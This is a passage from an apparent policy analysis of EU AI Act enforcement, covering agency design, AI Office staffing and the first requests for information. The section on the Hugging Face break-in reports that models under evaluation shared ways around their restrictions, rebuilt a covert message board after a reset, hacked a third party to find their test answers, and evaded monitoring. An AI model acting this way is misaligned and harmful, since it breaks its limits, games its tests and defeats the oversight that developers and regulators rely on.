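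The Commission would be the harder opponent. It would have to propose the law that took away its powers, and Zenner and Koomen observe that it welcomes centralisation when it benefits but resists handing power to independent bodies. Even after the law passed, it would keep some influence through the shortlist for the chair and the decision on which models carry systemic risk. The Act's computing threshold would make it difficult for the Commission to leave out a very large model as a favour.

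There are also good reasons to leave enforcement with the Commission for now. It can already fine GPAI developers, and it has experience with large technology companies. Christoph notes that it opened its first case against a very large platform, X, within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect. But it did not fine X until December 2025, more than two years after those duties began to apply, so central enforcement is not always fast. A new agency would still be slower at first. If it took about four years to become fully operational, as Bruegel expects of the anti-money-laundering authority, an agency founded in 2028 would be ready in about 2032.

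Bruegel adds that the people who enforce a law learn where it fails, and that the Commission needs them nearby while it is still rewriting the rules. In September 2025, Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* argued that the Commission could not be both a political body and a credible watchdog. By March 2026, Bruegel recommended an agency for the Digital Services Act only, because AI and the rules for it were changing too quickly. Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant parts of the AI Act will have been in force for two years when the new budget period begins. But two years is not long, and whether the rules settle depends more on how AI develops than on the law's age.

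They have a better answer to the claim that enforcement teams benefit from all being inside the Commission. They say the AI Office and the teams for the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act have struggled to coordinate even on shared problems such as deepfakes. The AI Omnibus limits the benefit further because, according to its preamble, officials may use information from a Digital Services Act case in an AI Act case, or vice versa, only if the company agrees.

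On balance, moving the GPAI rules to an agency now would interrupt enforcement that has barely begun, to guard against a danger that is plausible but nobody has yet observed under the AI Act. The argument for moving them would become much stronger if the Commission shelved a well-founded AI case during a trade dispute, but outsiders might never find out. A duty to publish the reasons for closing a GPAI investigation would help, and it would not require a new agency.

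### The review that the AI Act requires

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 how the AI Office is functioning, whether it has sufficient powers, and whether it needs an upgrade or more resources. The Commission must report the results to Parliament and the Council. A further assessment, due by August 2029, must consider the structure of enforcement and the "possible need for a Union agency". Both requirements resemble the reviews in Parliament's 2023 text.

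The Commission will therefore be judging one of its own departments and, in 2029, whether to give up some of its own power. Parliament and the Council can disagree with its findings, but they would normally need a Commission proposal to change the law. The timing also fits badly with the EU's budget, because the next seven-year budget period starts in January 2028, seven months before the first report is due. Koomen told Bertuzzi that if the EU misses this opportunity, it will have to wait seven years for another.

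## Whether the AI Office has enough staff and technical skill

Critics are arguing ahead of the 2028 review that the AI Office needs more people. Their figures can be confusing, because some cover the whole Office and others only the staff who enforce the AI Act. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists six units. The regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit enforce the Act, and the AI safety unit assesses the most capable models. The other four deal with areas such as robotics, AI in health care and innovation policy.

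In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would have 140 staff. That December, Voss (2024) complained in *Getting serious about AI rules* that it was far smaller and that only about a third of its people worked on the Act. The Office then grew, though apparently more slowly than planned. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it planned to add 35 people by the end of 2025, which would have brought it to about 160. Some months later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave an MEP a lower total, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

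*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave separate counts of staff in the enforcement units as the Office was about to gain its powers over GPAI developers. The latest count is from the New York Times, quoted by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

| Date | Whole AI Office | Staff who enforce the Act | Source |
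|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 planned | not given | Commission announcement |
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | not given | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | more than 140 | more than 40 in the AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | not given | 36 in the AI safety unit | Stan |
| July 2026 | not given | 71 in the two units together | Politis |
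| September 2026 | not given | about 40 in the AI safety unit | Uuk |

Headcounts for the AI safety unit differ slightly, perhaps because some include vacant posts or temporary staff. By subtraction, the compliance unit has about 35 people.

The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027, which would bring them to about 111. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported plans for 53 new staff to handle tasks expected from the AI Omnibus. In July 2026, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), mentioned 38 more people to monitor AI companies. These plans probably overlap, so adding them up would overstate the growth.

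Thirty-six people is a small team for this work. The Commission's list of systemic risks covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. If the unit split its staff evenly among these five risks, each would have about seven people, including managers and assistants, to follow every leading developer.

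### What slows hiring

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer found job adverts offering between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, on which EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to offer more to exceptional candidates. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, recommends that governments pay AI experts close to what industry does.

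Commission staff must also be EU citizens. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, told Transformer that very few AI experts qualify, and that those in demand often move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The Commission faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among its staff, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was an unwritten political wish and not a formal rule.

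Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute complains that recruitment takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The institute campaigns on AI risk and funds Transformer's publisher.

The Office was also slow to fill its senior technical posts. CFG complained that the Office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days into its setup. Both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. The Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as scientific adviser in summer 2026.

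The Office has still attracted some very good people. Transformer names Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. But at least two of the Office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

National authorities may have an even harder time. *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (Riley, 2025) reports that Kai Zenner told a conference in May 2025 that "most member states are almost broke". Zenner said countries already struggling to fund their data protection agencies were also losing the technical experts they needed to regulate AI, because technology companies paid far more. Zenner doubted that governments would put AI regulation ahead of public services, and thought that those investing heavily in AI companies would not want to enforce rules against them. Zenner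 was speaking mostly about the member states, but said the Commission faced the same competition for talent. Zenner expected authorities to need at least two to three years, until 2027 or 2028, to build up their capacity. The postponement of the rules for standalone high-risk systems to December 2027 gives them some of that time.

### The comparison with the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 and had about 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them in technical jobs. It can pay above usual civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders deliberately freed it from much of the government's bureaucracy. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to CFG's figures.

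AISI, however, is a research body that tests models and studies their risks, and it has no AI law to enforce. The AI Office needs lawyers who can defend its decisions in court and people to write guidance and check copyright policies, so total staff numbers are a poor measure of technical skill. It is fairer to compare AISI's 90 technical staff with the 40 or so people in the Office's AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, but the UK still has more than twice as many.

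A regulator can manage with fewer testers than a research institute, because it can make companies run tests and hand over the results. But its staff must be skilled enough to spot a weak test. The UK's experience suggests that hiring rules, as well as a shortage of experts, have slowed the Office's growth. AISI competes with the same companies for staff, but it hired faster under looser rules. The EU could change some of its rules, though opening Commission jobs to non-citizens would be politically harder than shortening the hiring procedure.

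### How many people would be enough?

Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. Virkkunen had promised the Digital Services Act team 200 staff by the same date, and Voss thought the AI rules deserved equal ambition. Most of the new staff would work on the most advanced models, because the units needed experts on every systemic risk and had to keep pace with the technology. Voss argued by analogy and did not estimate how much work the AI Act creates.

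The target was also unrealistic. It required growing from about 30 people to about 200 in a year. Seven months after the deadline, the two units had 71 people. If the 30 people in Voss's figure all worked in those units, the units grew by about 70% a year, which is fast for a public body.

The think tank Pour Demain set a lower target and a later date, recommending at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030. Christoph cites this recommendation and the think tank's finding that the Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts later asked the Commission for 160 people in an open letter, according to AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). AI Founders expects a team of 36 to act mostly on complaints, and thinks a team half the size of the target could check companies systematically.

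Growing from 36 to 160 staff in four years would require an increase of about 45% a year, or a net gain of 31 people a year. The Commission's plan for 2027 would enlarge the two units by about 56%. If the Commission fills the posts and the AI safety unit gets its share, the Office will be ahead of Pour Demain's schedule for a year. From 2028, growth depends on the EU's next seven-year budget.

### The Commission's reply

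Virkkunen told the MEP that most of the AI safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supported DG CNECT and its separate cybersecurity unit. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Virkkunen also pointed to the powers that the Office would gain in August 2026.

The Office can also call on outside experts, including the 60 members of its scientific panel, which first met only in summer 2026.

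Outside experts are a sensible source of specialist knowledge that the Office will rarely need, such as expertise on a particular kind of pathogen. But the Office still needs its own staff. Christoph observes that the pool of independent evaluators able to assess the most advanced models is even smaller than the Office's own team. Officials must also decide what to test, judge the results and turn them into a decision that will hold up in court.

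### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but the company did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

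In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters summarises an account of the events that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI was evaluating models in a closed test environment. Several copies began using an internal tool for distributing software as a message board, where they shared ways around the restrictions. OpenAI reset the board and fixed the flaws that had made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The sharing resumed and eventually led to the break-in at Hugging Face, where the models were looking for the answers to their own test. OpenAI's monitoring system missed the activity, which was discovered only about two months later because of an unrelated outage.

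OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning, some of which apparently described the actions as illegitimate. But such warning signs are of little use if nobody can find them among millions of test runs. To judge whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, the Office's staff would have to understand the test environment and the monitoring well enough to question the company's engineers.

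*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Benifei, Parliament's former co-rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission disputes this. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that on 31 July, the day Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, a Commission official said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed it before their incidents became public. Even if the official is right, the Commission relied on the companies to tell it.

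### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, which fits this date. Some accounts give 29 August instead, but *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes that as the day Virkkunen confirmed the requests.

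The Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said the Office left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many developers had published little or nothing about their training data, although the Act requires a summary.

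If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and fine the company if it fails to answer that one. In May, Christoph suggested sending early requests to every company that had signed the GPAI code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. This would make such questions routine, whereas waiting for an incident would make the Office look reactive. The copyright requests came close to following this advice, but the safety questions went to fewer companies and came after a summer of incidents.

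The Office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen spoke about the requests in Dublin in October, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office asked how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

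Three weeks is a quick start, and rejecting the volunteered documents suggests someone had read them critically. But sending questions is the easiest part of enforcement. Voss, a party colleague of von der Leyen, said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. In November three organisations, including Pour Demain, published an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure that the requests are followed by evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market bans.

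### Shortage of staff or gap in the law?

More staff would not have solved every problem with the Hugging Face case. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the duty to report serious incidents, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal.

DIGITAL SME points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. Both arguments can be right, because the break-in also involved a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The Office therefore has a better legal basis for asking about Sol than about the unreleased model, which may be more dangerous. Legal experts disagree about how far the Act applies, and no court has ruled on this.

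The gap matters because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. AI laws in California and Illinois cover parts of the development process, though 虎嗅网's article notes that their main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. Küsters suggests that the Commission could explain in guidance or the code of practice how companies should report incidents during testing. That would be quicker than amending the Act, but guidance cannot create a duty that the Act excludes.

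Other delays are harder to blame on the law. In 2024 Voss complained that companies had waited months for a template for the training data summary, and that the Commission had begun consulting on banned uses only three months before the bans applied. The Act's advisory forum, which represents companies and civil society, was also late. Applications closed in September 2025, but in April 2026 civil society groups were still protesting about the delay, in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The forum held its second meeting in November 2026. A shortage of staff, slow procedures or both could explain these delays.

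Extra technical staff would probably help most with checking what companies report. The November letter argues that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including how much computing power a company used and how its model performed in tests. The Office can already legally demand access to a model and test it, but it needs people who can design tests that the developer has not prepared for.
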